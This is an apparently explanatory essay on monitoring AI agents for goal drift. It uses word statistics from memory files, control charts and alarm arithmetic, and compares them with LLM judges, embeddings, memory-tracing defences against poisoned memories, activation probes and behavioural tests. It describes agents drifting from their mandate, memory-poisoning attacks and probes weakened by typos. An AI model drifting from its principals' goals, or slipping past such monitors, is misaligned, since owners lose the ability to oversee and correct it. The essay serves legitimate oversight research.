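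The simulation doesn't closely match the problem of detecting drift. It compared 250 people whose networks the researchers had deliberately made different, whereas a monitor has to notice a possibly smaller change within one agent. A correlation of 0.5 is also a modest standard. The researchers calculated that it would give a study with 200 people in each group an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, but the owner of the bicycle shop has only one assistant to study.

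### The argument for applying this to agents

Anyone who wants to use these methods on a memory store needs five premises:

1. People's answers reflect associations that last, and not only what is on their minds at the moment.
2. Those associations change when people's goals change.
3. Words that occur together in writing reveal the same associations.
4. AI agents resemble people in these respects.
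5. An agent's notes can be compared fairly from one month to the next.

The repeated ratings and the two-task experiments support premise 1 for particular words and links, but give little support for measures of a whole network. The other premises need different evidence.

### Whether associations follow goals

The studies above related networks to age, creativity, education and memory, not to people's goals. Even the links to mental abilities were often weak. In the study of animal ratings, network structure typically shared only about 3% of its variation with vocabulary, working memory and similar measures.

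The German word association study compares the most common responses in six languages, which Aeschbach and colleagues suggest can indicate what is important in a culture. "Money" comes first in German, English and Slovene, and "work", "love" and "food" also rank highly in several languages. However, a word can be a common response for reasons other than its importance to people. English speakers give "green" and "red" more often than "love" or "work" because so many things have those colours.

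In the shop assistant's notes, "customer" might be linked to everything for the same reason.

Experience also changes networks. College attendance accounted for 5% to 27% of the variation in network structure among older adults, depending on the measure, but almost none among younger adults. Wulff, Hills and Mata suggest that people's networks diverge as they accumulate different experiences over a lifetime. Similarly, the shop assistant will form new associations as it learns which courier loses parcels and which helmets crack, even if its goals don't change.

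Some theories of motivation describe goals as linked in an associative network to the means of achieving them. If that is right, a new goal should create new links. But the strength of a link doesn't show which word stands for the goal and which for the means. "Discount" and "complaint" could become linked because the assistant uses discounts to settle complaints, which is good service, or because it uses complaints as an opening to sell something.

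### Text compared with free association

Researchers can test premise 3 by checking how well networks built from text match people's associations. Aeschbach and colleagues used free associations and two text-based language models to predict people's judgments of how closely two German words are related. Averaged over six sets of judgments, the best free association method had a correlation of 0.73 with people's answers. The text models had correlations of 0.52 and 0.49, although they were trained on far more text than any agent is likely to write.

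Text was worse than free association at some tasks, but one of the text models was slightly better at predicting ratings of individual words, such as how concrete they are. Combining the two sources predicted these ratings best, so writing and free association seem to contain partly different information.

Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2024) made a more direct comparison in the supplement to the 2024 preprint of the simulation study. They fitted their formula, which used word frequency and similarities learned from text, to real people's first responses. At best, its response probabilities correlated with people's at 0.45. This is also a limitation of the simulation, because its simulated people did not answer much like real ones.

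The networks can also differ in shape. Gruenenfelder, Recchia and colleagues (2015) compared several models with people's free associations in *Graph-Theoretic Properties of Networks Based on Word Association Norms*. All three models based on the contexts words appear in predicted more clustering than the free associations contained. A high clustering coefficient in an agent's notes could therefore come from the method rather than the agent.

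Writers also leave out what their readers already know. The shop assistant has no reason to note that refunds involve money, even if that would be its first answer to the cue. Large collections of text are poor for studying individuals because researchers often don't know who wrote what. That objection doesn't apply to an agent's daily log, which normally has a known author and date.

### Free associations from a language model

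Haim and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, complete their tasks. They gave it a persona for each human participant, based on details such as nationality, age, field of study and parents' education. Unlike the human networks, the model's networks were nearly identical for the more and less creative groups.

Despite this result, language models may still have distinctive associations. The personas' details did not describe creativity, so they were unlikely to make the model imitate it. Haim and colleagues intended the answers only as a baseline for the human networks, and larger models they tried gave less consistent answers.

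Still, it suggests a problem for premise 4. A person's associations come from a lifetime of personal experience, but most of an agent's come from its model's training. The text an agent reads at the start of a session, including its long-term file, sets it apart from other agents. If a description of a person barely changes the associations a model gives, a few pages of notes about refunds might not change them much either. This could also be an advantage, because an agent that gave nearly the same answers every time would be easier to monitor than people who repeat only 53% of theirs.

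### Cues and responses in a memory file

Premise 5 is false for memory files as agents normally write them. In a free association study, the researcher chooses the cues and every participant gives the same number of responses. In the shop, customers largely determine what the assistant writes about, and the amount of text changes from week to week.

Suppose "offer" and "discount" always appear alongside the same 20 equally likely words. Counting repeats, the notes contain 3 of these words near each term in March and 30 in April, a busier month. By the calculation above, the measured link would rise from about 0.14 to 0.6, even though the assistant uses both terms exactly as before. Sampling an equal number of notes about each subject from both months would remove this effect, but it would limit each month's sample to the amount of text available in the quieter month.

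Memory files also resemble snowball sampling, a version of free association in which a person's own answers become the next cues. Wulff and colleagues warn that this method makes people harder to compare, because an early answer can send two similar people in different directions. The shop assistant reads its long-term file, acts on it and writes new notes, so two copies could end up with different networks because only one of them dealt with a broken helmet in the first week.

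### A proposal for a fixed set of cues

An owner could copy the stronger design by putting the same cue words to the agent at regular intervals, instead of relying on whatever it happens to write. This is a proposal, and the results from people don't establish that it would detect drift. It might work as follows:

1. Choose about 100 cues in several groups of related words, such as service, sales, stock and repairs, plus some words that have nothing to do with the shop.
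2. Start a new session on a copy of the agent, with its current instructions and long-term file loaded. Leave out the last two days' notes, so that yesterday's customers don't dominate the answers.
3. Give the agent one cue, ask for the first three words that come to mind, then close the session without saving anything to the agent's memory.
4. Repeat this about 30 times for every cue, always with the same wording and model settings.

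The numbers are based on the simulation, where mixed cues and a moderate number of responses did reasonably well. Using a separate session for each question keeps one answer from affecting the next. Discarding the copy afterwards keeps the test from becoming part of the agent's memory.

If the owner has kept old versions of the files, the comparison can be better controlled than any study of people. The owner could load the March and June files into separate copies of the same model on the same afternoon and give both copies the same cues. Any difference between the two sets of answers would then have to come from the files or from chance. In ordinary notes, a difference could also come from a new model or a busy month. Giving the March copy all the cues twice would show how large a difference chance produces.

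Collecting more data would also be easy. Suppose the March copy's first answer to "complaint" is a word about helping the customer 40% of the time, and the June copy's is 20% of the time. About 80 answers from each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Correcting for tests of 100 cues would raise the number needed from each copy to about 190. An owner could collect these answers in a day, whereas detecting a comparable change in the PMI of two rare words would take years of notes.

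The answers to particular cues would be the best results to compare. Clustering and path length are less reliable in people, and they don't show whether service or sales has become more prominent. Relatedness judgments would also be worth trying, since they did better than free association in the simulation. For instance, the agent could rate all 190 pairs of 20 words, including how closely "complaint" is related to "urgent" and to "discount".

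The main drawback is that the model has to reread the agent's files for every question. A test with 100 cues and 30 repetitions takes 3,000 sessions, whereas counting words in existing notes takes very little computation. An owner could start with 20 cues and use the full set only if something looked unusual.

Collecting more answers would not help if they had little to do with the agent's priorities. An assistant ordered to clear the winter stock may well answer "discount" to almost everything, so the owner would still need to check the dated mandate. The test would also miss changes that have not reached the files it loads. And an agent can give the right answers while doing the wrong thing, as when the models in Menon and colleagues' experiments named the correct goal but kept the wrong shares.

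The simulated stock market would be a good place to test the method, because trades there provide a separate measure of drift. Researchers could give the portfolio managers memory files, save copies before and after the period of pressure, and compare the answers obtained from each copy for words such as "profit", "emissions" and "client". If the method works, answers should change more in agents whose trades drifted than in agents that kept to their goal under the same pressure. A third group, whose goal the researchers had openly changed, would show whether the method can distinguish drift from obedience to a new goal.

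## False alarms and missed drift

A fall in PMI, a shift in topic shares or a new answer to a cue word becomes a warning only once the owner decides how large a change should trigger an alarm. A low threshold sends the owner to read the logs of agents that haven't changed, while a high one lets drifting agents go unnoticed. Four quantities describe how well an alarm works:

- The false alarm rate is the share of checks on undrifted agents that raise an alarm.
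- Sensitivity is the share of drifted agents that the monitor detects.
- The base rate is the share of all agents that have drifted.
- The average time between false alarms is how long an undrifted agent typically runs before the next one.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner tests the assistant's notes once a week, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or 41%. False alarms come once every 100 weeks on average. To keep the yearly chance to 5%, the owner would need a weekly rate of about 0.1%.

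Tracking more statistics produces more false alarms. If 45 word pairs are each tested weekly at the 5% level, an unchanged agent triggers an average of 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false alarms a week. If the pairs vary independently, about 90% of weeks contain at least one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk across the 45 pairs, as before, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.0011. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/45, the second with 0.05 × 2/45 and so on, then accepts everything up to the last one that passes. Suppose the smallest values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni accepts only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the first three, but it allows up to 5% of accepted results to be false, on average.

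Both corrections cover only one week's tests, so an unchanged agent still has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and up to a 93% chance of at least one over a year. A Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs and all 52 weeks would require a p-value of about 0.00002. Few real changes could produce a p-value that small in a few hundred paragraphs, so it is usually better to track fewer statistics.

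The base rate matters when one person watches many agents. Suppose 10 agents out of 1,000 have drifted, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not drifted | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

Only 8 of the 57.5 alarms, or 14%, are real. Perfect sensitivity would raise this to just 17%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 62%. The owner could also wait for a second alarm, based on a fresh month of notes. If the errors were random, about 72% of double alarms would be real, though the monitor would catch only 6.4 of the 10 drifting agents. Waiting helps much less when false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a long spring sale. Nobody knows how common drift is among agents in ordinary use, so the share of a monitor's alarms that would be real is also unknown.

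### Control charts

Factories have long had to check the same process repeatedly, and their standard tool is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a limit. The oldest type, the Shewhart chart, tests each measurement separately, usually with limits three standard deviations from the normal average. Two later types combine measurements, so they can detect small, lasting changes.

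A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations from the average. In the shop, service normally fills 60% of the notes, with a weekly standard deviation of about 10 points. Let y be the number of standard deviations by which this week's share falls short of 60%. Each week, the program calculates

C = max(0, previous C + y − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift back to zero when nothing has changed. A second sum watches for rises.

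An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gives recent weeks more weight. With a weight of 0.2, the new average is 0.2 times this week's share plus 0.8 times last week's average. The alarm limit for a fall is then about 50.2%. Here are both charts for nine invented weeks in which the true share has dropped to about 50%:

| Week | Service share | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.3 | 58.4% |
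| 2 | 44% | 1.4 | 55.5% |
| 3 | 56% | 1.3 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 48% | 2.0 | 54.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 1.5 | 55.3% |
| 6 | 40% | 3.0 | 52.2% |
| 7 | 52% | 3.3 | 52.2% |
| 8 | 44% | 4.4 | 50.5% |
| 9 | 48% | 5.1 | 50.0% |

Both charts raise an alarm in week 9. A Shewhart chart would not have, because no single week fell below 30%. The CUSUM also suggests that the change began in week 1, since the sum was last at zero just before then.

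*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares how many measurements each chart needs on average before it raises an alarm:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With weekly measurements, one false alarm every 465 measurements on average is about one every nine years for a single agent and a single statistic. Someone tracking that statistic for 1,000 agents would get about two false alarms a week.

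The first row is an average run length. *Detecting the start of an influenza outbreak* explains why this describes an EWMA chart better than a false alarm rate per check does. The chance of an alarm is not constant, because it depends on how close the average was to the limit the week before.

Making false alarms rarer slows detection, but the added delay can be modest. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) gives a formula for the shortest achievable delay when false alarms are rare. It is roughly the natural logarithm of the average run length to a false alarm, divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. For a shift of one standard deviation, that divergence is 0.5 nats, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/0.5, or about five weeks, to the delay.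 For a shift half as large, it adds about 18 weeks.

All of these figures assume that the owner knows the normal average and standard deviation, but in practice the owner has to estimate them from a baseline period. Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022) warn that a short baseline can make the limits too wide or too narrow, in a tutorial for psychologists titled *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*. With four weeks of notes, the estimated average is typically off by half a standard deviation. An unchanged agent then appears to have shifted by that much, and the CUSUM raises a false alarm after about 38 weeks instead of 465. With 28 weeks of notes, the typical error falls to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

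### Why correlated notes break the limits

Control charts usually assume that measurements are independent, but an assistant that spends one week on a product recall will probably still be writing about it the next. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and halves with every further week, high weeks tend to follow high weeks, and averaging cancels out less of the variation. The EWMA's true standard deviation is then about 1.5 times what the usual formula gives, so an unchanged agent spends about 5% of weeks outside the limits instead of 0.3%, although these weeks tend to come in runs. *The CHEWMA Chart*, a paper on climate monitoring for cultural heritage, describes EWMA and CUSUM charts as particularly sensitive to this correlation.

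Correlation affects Shewhart charts differently. *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* (Wieringa, 1998) shows that if the limits reflect the full spread of the data, correlation makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of real shifts. Widening the limits is therefore not always the right way for an owner to correct for correlation.

One remedy is to adjust the limits until false alarms come at the intended rate. Another is to predict each week's share from the previous week's and chart only the prediction errors, or residuals. Wieringa found that adjusted limits worked better when the correlation was positive, as it would be here. A residual chart partly adapts to the change it should detect. If the service share falls by ten points for good and the correlation is 0.5, the first residual is ten points lower than usual, but later ones are only five points lower because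 the prediction has also fallen by five. With adjusted limits, a Shewhart chart performed almost as well at a correlation of 0.6 as on independent data, but considerably worse at 0.9.

Some of the correlation comes from circumstances that the owner can record, such as a sale or a holiday. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) simulated daily mood ratings that depended on unpleasant events, weekends and the onset of depression. It compared an ordinary EWMA chart with versions that first adjusted each rating for the day's circumstances. The adjusted charts detected depression up to 16 days sooner on average, without producing earlier false alarms, and improved most when events strongly affected mood. The shop's owner could similarly check the inbox for complaints and use one normal average for weeks with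 many and another for weeks with few.

### A test on 805 saved memory stores

Gupta and colleagues ran the closest direct test of alarms based on memory stores, but they tried to predict falling accuracy rather than goal drift. An assistant may drift towards sales while getting better at its work, or forget which courier handles returns while keeping its priorities. The test also did not include PMI or topic shares. It did examine whether statistics of the stored text change before the agent's performance does, which matters for any such monitor.

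The data were 805 snapshots (saved copies of memory stores) that Zhang and colleagues released with their study of faulty rewriting. The snapshots came from 154 runs using 13 memory methods, on tasks such as online shopping, household chores and puzzles. After a certain number of tasks, the agent took a fixed set of test tasks with its memory frozen. Only 82 runs had both enough snapshots and matching accuracy scores.

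The theory under test was that an agent's memories become more alike as it rewrites them, until it confuses them and its accuracy falls. Gupta and colleagues chose 14 statistics in advance, along with the direction in which each should change:

- Seven measured similarity between entries, including the average similarity of all pairs and each entry's distance from its nearest neighbour.
- Four measured how often searches of the memory returned the same few entries.
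- Three measured how densely the entries were linked and how far the links were concentrated on a few of them.

A change-point program searched each run for the points where accuracy first began to fall and where each statistic first began to move in the expected direction. The lead is the number of tasks from the change in the statistic to the fall in accuracy. If the entries began to crowd together after 150 tasks and accuracy began to fall after 200, the lead is +50 tasks.

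None of the statistics gave a reliable warning. Some were calculated in several ways, which made 28 tests in all. Distance to the nearest neighbour had the best result, with a median lead of 50 tasks and a p-value of 0.0053, but the Benjamini-Hochberg correction raised the p-value to 0.105, above the 0.05 threshold. Average similarity, the main candidate, had a median lead of zero.

The test had little power to detect an effect because the program seldom found both turning points in the same run. Nearest-neighbour distance had 18 usable runs, average similarity had seven, and some statistics had none. Judging by the corrected figures, only 20 of the 28 tests had any data. If so, a single successful statistic would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. With seven runs, even a positive lead in every run would give a p-value of about 0.008 in a simple test, which is too high to pass. Gupta and colleagues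 accept that their result doesn't rule out every effect.

A secondary analysis allowed more comparisons by using the first checkpoint after accuracy peaked as the reference point, instead of the start of the decline. Of the 28 tests, 19 remained significant after correction. Nearest-neighbour distance changed a median of 50 tasks before the reference point, now based on 51 runs, and similarity among the closest pairs changed 75 tasks before it.

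This evidence is weaker than it looks. The reference point may not mark a real decline, because every series that doesn't end at its peak has a checkpoint after the peak, even if accuracy only varied by chance. Two of the six settings also supplied 45 of the 51 runs. Most importantly, the number of stored entries and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read) also changed a median of 50 tasks before the reference point, so much of the apparent warning could reflect a growing store. In a separate comparison of 108 series, accuracy moved before the statistics in 63% of cases and after them in 31%.

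Gupta and colleagues then trained two classifiers, programs that combined the statistics to predict whether accuracy would soon fall below that of an agent without memory. They applied them unchanged to new runs of up to 5,000 crafting tasks, with predictions over three time spans:

| Classifier | False alarms on stable stores | Alarms after success had fallen to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 168 of 240 (70.0%) | 0 of 36 |
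| Gradient boosting | 105 of 240 (43.8%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Both | 273 of 480 (56.9%) | 13 of 72 (18%) |

An alarm was about three times as likely on a stable store as on one that had already failed. This was a hard test because the new runs differed from the training data in their tasks, language model and memory design. All the failures in the table came from a single run. Still, an owner who took alarm thresholds from somebody else's agents would also be applying them in conditions they weren't set for.

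That one failure happened because the agent put its whole memory into every prompt, and the memory outgrew the model's limit of 272,000 tokens. The memory held 258,952 tokens after 2,000 tasks and 291,064 after 2,250, by which time the success rate had dropped from between 4% and 8% to zero. A straight line through the first two recorded token counts would have predicted the overflow at task 2,055. The memory actually passed the limit at about task 2,102, so the prediction would have been off by 2.2%.

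The most useful lesson for drift monitoring is to compare every complex statistic with the size of the memory store. A semantic network adds nothing if a word count would have given the same warning. A drift monitor also needs to be tested on agents whose goals are known to have changed, because a statistic could fail to predict accuracy and still respond to a change in priorities, or the reverse.

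### Early warnings of depression

Gupta and colleagues applied the same rules to every memory store. Psychologists who try to predict relapse into depression have instead compared each patient only with that patient's own past.

Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, studied 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness on a smartphone five times a day for four months. The first 28 days served as each person's baseline, and the researchers then used an EWMA chart to detect any rise above it. They charted daily averages to reduce correlation between neighbouring ratings.

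Depression returned in 22 people, and the chart detected a rise in restlessness in 15 of them (68%). In 10 of the 15, the alarm came at least a month before the relapse. The chart also gave a false alarm for 5 of the 19 people who stayed well (26%). Smit and Snippe had set the limits for one false alarm every 318 days, so roughly a quarter of stable patients should have one over three months. The actual rate was close to the planned one, although with only 19 people the true rate could be from about 9% to 51%.

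A chart that also reacted to falls would have raised many more false alarms, because restlessness fell significantly in 11 of the 19 stable patients. Smit and Snippe suggest that this happened because people tend to report more negative feelings at the start of a study. An agent's first weeks can be unusual too, so an owner should decide in advance which direction of change counts as a warning.

Other studies tried different signals, some on the same 41 patients. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) used EWMA charts for several emotions and for repetitive negative thinking. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024) looked for larger swings in feelings as well as changes in their average level, and found that checking both improved detection for most of the emotions.

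A further group of studies looked for critical slowing down. In this theory, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive measurements become more alike and their fluctuations grow. *Risk Ahead* tested for this with activity sensors in 25 people who were stopping antidepressants. *Detecting Impending Symptom Transitions Using Early-Warning Signals in Individuals Receiving Treatment* looked for it before sudden improvements during therapy. The table shows how often each signal appeared in people who did and did not go through the change:

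| Signal | Before a change | Without a change |
|---|---|---|
| More restlessness | 68% | 26% |
| More repetitive negative thinking | 82% | 42% |
| More stress, irritation and restlessness | 45% | 11% |
| Larger swings in feelings | 23% to 36% | 0% to 16% |
| Slowing down in physical activity | 50% | 22% |
| Disturbed daily rhythm of activity | 25% | 44% |
| Successive moods more alike, before improvement | 89% | 62.5% |

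The most sensitive signals also gave the most false alarms, and the disturbed daily rhythm was more common in people whose depression did not return. In *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025) found signs of slowing down before only 32.9% of relapses, which they considered a serious obstacle to clinical use.

Personal baselines can evidently give useful warnings, but a drift monitor would probably do worse than these results suggest. Each patient answered the same question about 540 times, while an agent's notes vary in subject and length. Relapse was also common. In the restlessness study, 15 of 20 alarms were right, but more than half of the patients relapsed. At a base rate of 1%, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, fewer than 3% of alarms would be right.

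### A monitoring procedure

No one has yet shown that a monitor of this kind detects goal drift. An owner or researcher who wanted to find out could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the statistics in advance. Choose perhaps three, such as the share of notes on service and the PMI between two groups of words. Write down the word lists, the counting unit, the baseline, the direction that counts as a warning and how long a change must last. Include the number of words written as a control for size.

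2. Calibrate on undrifted runs. Let copies of the agent work through recorded or simulated messages, and check what they did to confirm that they kept their priorities. Include a spring sale, a new project, a model update and an authorised change of mandate, because a monitor tested only in quiet weeks will seem too reliable. Adjust the limits until false alarms are as rare as intended. Showing with 95% confidence that the weekly rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent weeks without a false alarm, or 12 copies running for six months each. Simulated weeks can pass much faster than real ones.

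3. Plant known drift. In other copies, shift the priorities by different amounts, some suddenly and some over months, and confirm the shift from the order in which the agent handles its work. A direct instruction to put sales first is a poor test on its own, since the agent may copy the instruction into its notes. Pressure from simulated customers or a temporary sales goal would be closer to natural drift. Twenty runs are a bare minimum. If the monitor catches 16 of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

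4. Set the threshold by the cost of review. In the example with 1,000 agents, half an hour of reading per alarm comes to about 29 hours and finds eight drifting agents. Reading every agent's logs would take 500 hours and find ten. An alarm that is right only 14% of the time is therefore well worth having if it leads to a short review. If it shuts the agent down, the same threshold stops about 50 healthy agents, and a much stricter one makes sense. Where undetected drift could do serious harm, it may be worth accepting more false alarms.

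5. Test the finished monitor on new runs without adjusting anything. Repeat the calibration whenever the model, the memory software or the template for the notes changes.

6. Report the misses. State how many planted drifts the monitor failed to detect, how large they were, and how long the agent had been acting on its new priorities before each successful alarm. Reviewing agents that raised no alarm is a useful extra check, but a small sample will rarely find a miss. In the same example, two drifting agents remain among about 942 without an alarm, and a random review of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including either of them.

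## How word statistics compare with other ways of detecting drift

Even a well-tested word monitor is worth running only if it detects drift that other methods miss, or detects the same drift at lower cost. The most obvious alternative is to have a language model read the same notes. Other methods compare texts by meaning, trace an agent's actions to particular memories, or examine the internals of the model that runs the agent.

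### A language model that reads the notes

The owner can give a language model the mandate and the agent's notes or transcripts, and ask whether the agent still follows the mandate. Unlike a word count, a capable model can distinguish "refunds are urgent" from "refunds are no longer urgent". If the owner also provides the inbox, the model can check whether customers were mostly asking about sales.

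The amount of text isn't much of an obstacle to having a model read the memory files. An assistant that writes 300 words a day produces about 110,000 a year, or roughly 150,000 tokens, which some models can read in a single prompt. Transcripts are much longer, but OpenAI uses a model to monitor those too. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but nobody knows how many problems both missed.

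Model readers don't always agree with one another. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, studied state drift, in which an agent has the current facts in front of it but acts on an outdated or incomplete version. State drift is more like the shop assistant's stale note about the clearance than a change of goals, but the study still gives some idea of how consistently models can diagnose drift.

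DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o each judged 36 wrong answers to questions about long conversations. Both blamed drift in 16 cases, neither did in 9, and they disagreed on 11. They therefore agreed 69.4% of the time, but two judges who blamed drift this often would agree 51.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

(0.694 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.37

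Two passes by DeepSeek-V4 agreed on 28 of the 36 cases, although both used the same instructions and the model's most repeatable setting. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for this comparison. A yes-or-no decision with eight disagreements in 36 cases can't have a kappa above 0.58, so the figure may refer to a longer list of failure types.

The judges agreed on why the wrong fact had been used instead of the right one no more often than chance would predict. In 12 cases chosen to be hard, one human annotator blamed drift once and the other three times, while the model judge blamed it six times. An owner who relied on one model's verdict might therefore overestimate drift.

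A language model that reads an agent's records can also miss most drift. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested older monitors on agents' records from computer, finance and medical tasks. One of them, R-Judge, has a language model review the record for risks. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless runs, but its F1 score on drifting runs was only about 29 to 32 out of 100. F1 combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of alarms that are right, so if nearly all its alarms were right, R-Judge caught one drifting run in five or six. The tests ran such monitors on GPT-4o and two small open models, so a stronger model might do better.

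The model that reads the notes can itself change when its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having this judge regularly re-score a fixed set of examples that people have labelled. Because the examples stay the same, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The shop's owner could keep a few dozen labelled notes for this purpose.

### Embeddings without access to the model

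*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that looks for "persona drift" in coding agents, such as forgetting a user's rules or repeating mistakes the user has already pointed out. It needs no access to the agent's weights. It compares each user request with 60 short sentences called anchors, 25 describing good practice and 35 describing known mistakes. An embedding model turns the request and the anchors into vectors. The drift score is the request's average similarity to the three closest good anchors, minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. Each score takes about 0.16 seconds to compute on an ordinary processor.

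Wang compared the tool with simpler methods on 100 invented requests, half of them examples of bad practice. Wang measured each method's AUC, the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen bad case a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method has 1.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Keyword matching | 0.62 |
| Embeddings, with a generic list of keywords as anchors | 0.75 |
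| Embeddings, with carefully written anchors | 0.92 |

The top score makes the tool look better than it is, because Wang had added ten anchors based on requests that the tool got wrong in the same test. Before those anchors were added, its AUC was 0.84. With only 100 requests, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.06, so part of the gap between keywords and generic embeddings may be luck. In the abstract, Wang also reports an AUC of 0.83 on held-out real requests, but in the section on that test, Wang describes the results as still to come.

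The wording of the anchors mattered most. General maxims such as "verify before claiming done" gave an AUC of 0.51, while concrete first-person sentences about a task raised it to 0.79. For the shop, "I answer the complaint before I send the offer" might therefore be a better anchor than "customer service comes before sales".

The tool's main weakness for detecting goal drift is that it scores what the user asks for, not what the agent writes or does. The shop assistant could begin to neglect complaints while its owner's requests stayed the same. Wang did not test the method on agents' notes.

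### Tracing an action to a memory

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, look for memories that cause an agent to act differently. Suppose the shop assistant retrieves four memories before answering a complaint. In the training stage, the method works as follows:

1. Save the agent's state just before it acts.
2. Rewrite one of the memories to remove anything suspicious, and leave the rest alone.
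3. Let the agent continue from the saved state, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one.
4. Record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a breach of the rules or rescued a failed task.
5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result.

Replaying every task like this would be too slow in normal use. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict the results from the task, the memories and what the agent had done so far. On three sets of poisoned memories, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the small model had AUCs of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.83. Claude Opus 5, given the same information and a few examples, had AUCs of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.73.

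A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. In the hardest set, about 4% of memories caused drift. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught 55% of the harmful ones, so only about one in five flagged memories would have been harmful.

As a defence, DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds to each task, compared with 8.5 seconds for a language model that simply inspected the memories. In one test, DriftGuard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47% to 5%, while the language model cut it to 18%.

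Pan and colleagues argue that you can't tell from a memory's content alone whether it causes drift. In their example, an airline-booking agent retrieves a strange-looking but harmless memory and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. Word counts have the same problem. Content still carries some information, since the detector's AUCs fell only to 0.87, 0.86 and 0.78 without the record of the agent's earlier actions.

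DriftGuard is designed to detect a single bad memory. But the shop assistant's priorities might shift because of forty notes about successful discounts, each true and harmless alone. Rewriting any one of them would change nothing, so DriftGuard could fail to flag any of the forty. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't capture interactions between memories. Word statistics are better suited to detecting this kind of slow accumulation.

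### Probes on a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples. *Goal-Drift Probes*, presented at ICML 2026, used probes on Qwen2.5-7B while it did simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark. The probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on two newly collected sets of runs.

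Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a similar probe in *Doomed from the Start* to predict failure early in a run. With the same model and benchmark, they had an AUC of 0.815. The two results are compatible, because failure should be easier to predict shortly before it happens. But the difference matters when false alarms must be rare. If scores for failing and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.989 catches about 82% of failures at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with about 14% for a probe with an AUC of 0.815.

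Ruan and colleagues also compared probes with easily computed measures of visible behaviour, including the length of the agent's output and how often error words had appeared in the replies it received. They used each method to stop failing runs early while keeping 95% of the successful ones. In a simulated web shop, probes saved 41.6% of the computation and visible measures saved 9.9%. Adding the visible measures to the probes brought no improvement. Word statistics may also perform worse than probes and add little to them, although a count of error words would not be expected to reveal much about an agent's priorities.

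The probes in both studies predict failed tasks rather than changed goals, and an assistant that has come to put sales first may succeed at everything it tries. Probes also need labelled examples, fresh calibration when conditions change, and access to activations, which customers of commercial models don't normally have. They can also be fragile. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi found that about three ordinary typos per message cut one probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points, though letting the probe read a short fixed text after the message recovered nearly all of the loss.

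### Repeated behavioural tests

The most direct way to detect drift is to give the agent the same kind of choice repeatedly and record what it does. Menon and colleagues did this in the stock-trading simulation. To test whether a model had switched goals, they required its average drift from the old goal to exceed 0.8 over the last ten steps, so one odd trade couldn't decide the result.

The shop's owner could load the assistant's current files into a copy and give it simulated inboxes that contain both complaints and sales leads. If the original assistant answers a lead before a complaint in 5% of inboxes and a drifted one does so in 20%, testing about 75 inboxes at each date would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. These tests would cost far more to run than a word count.

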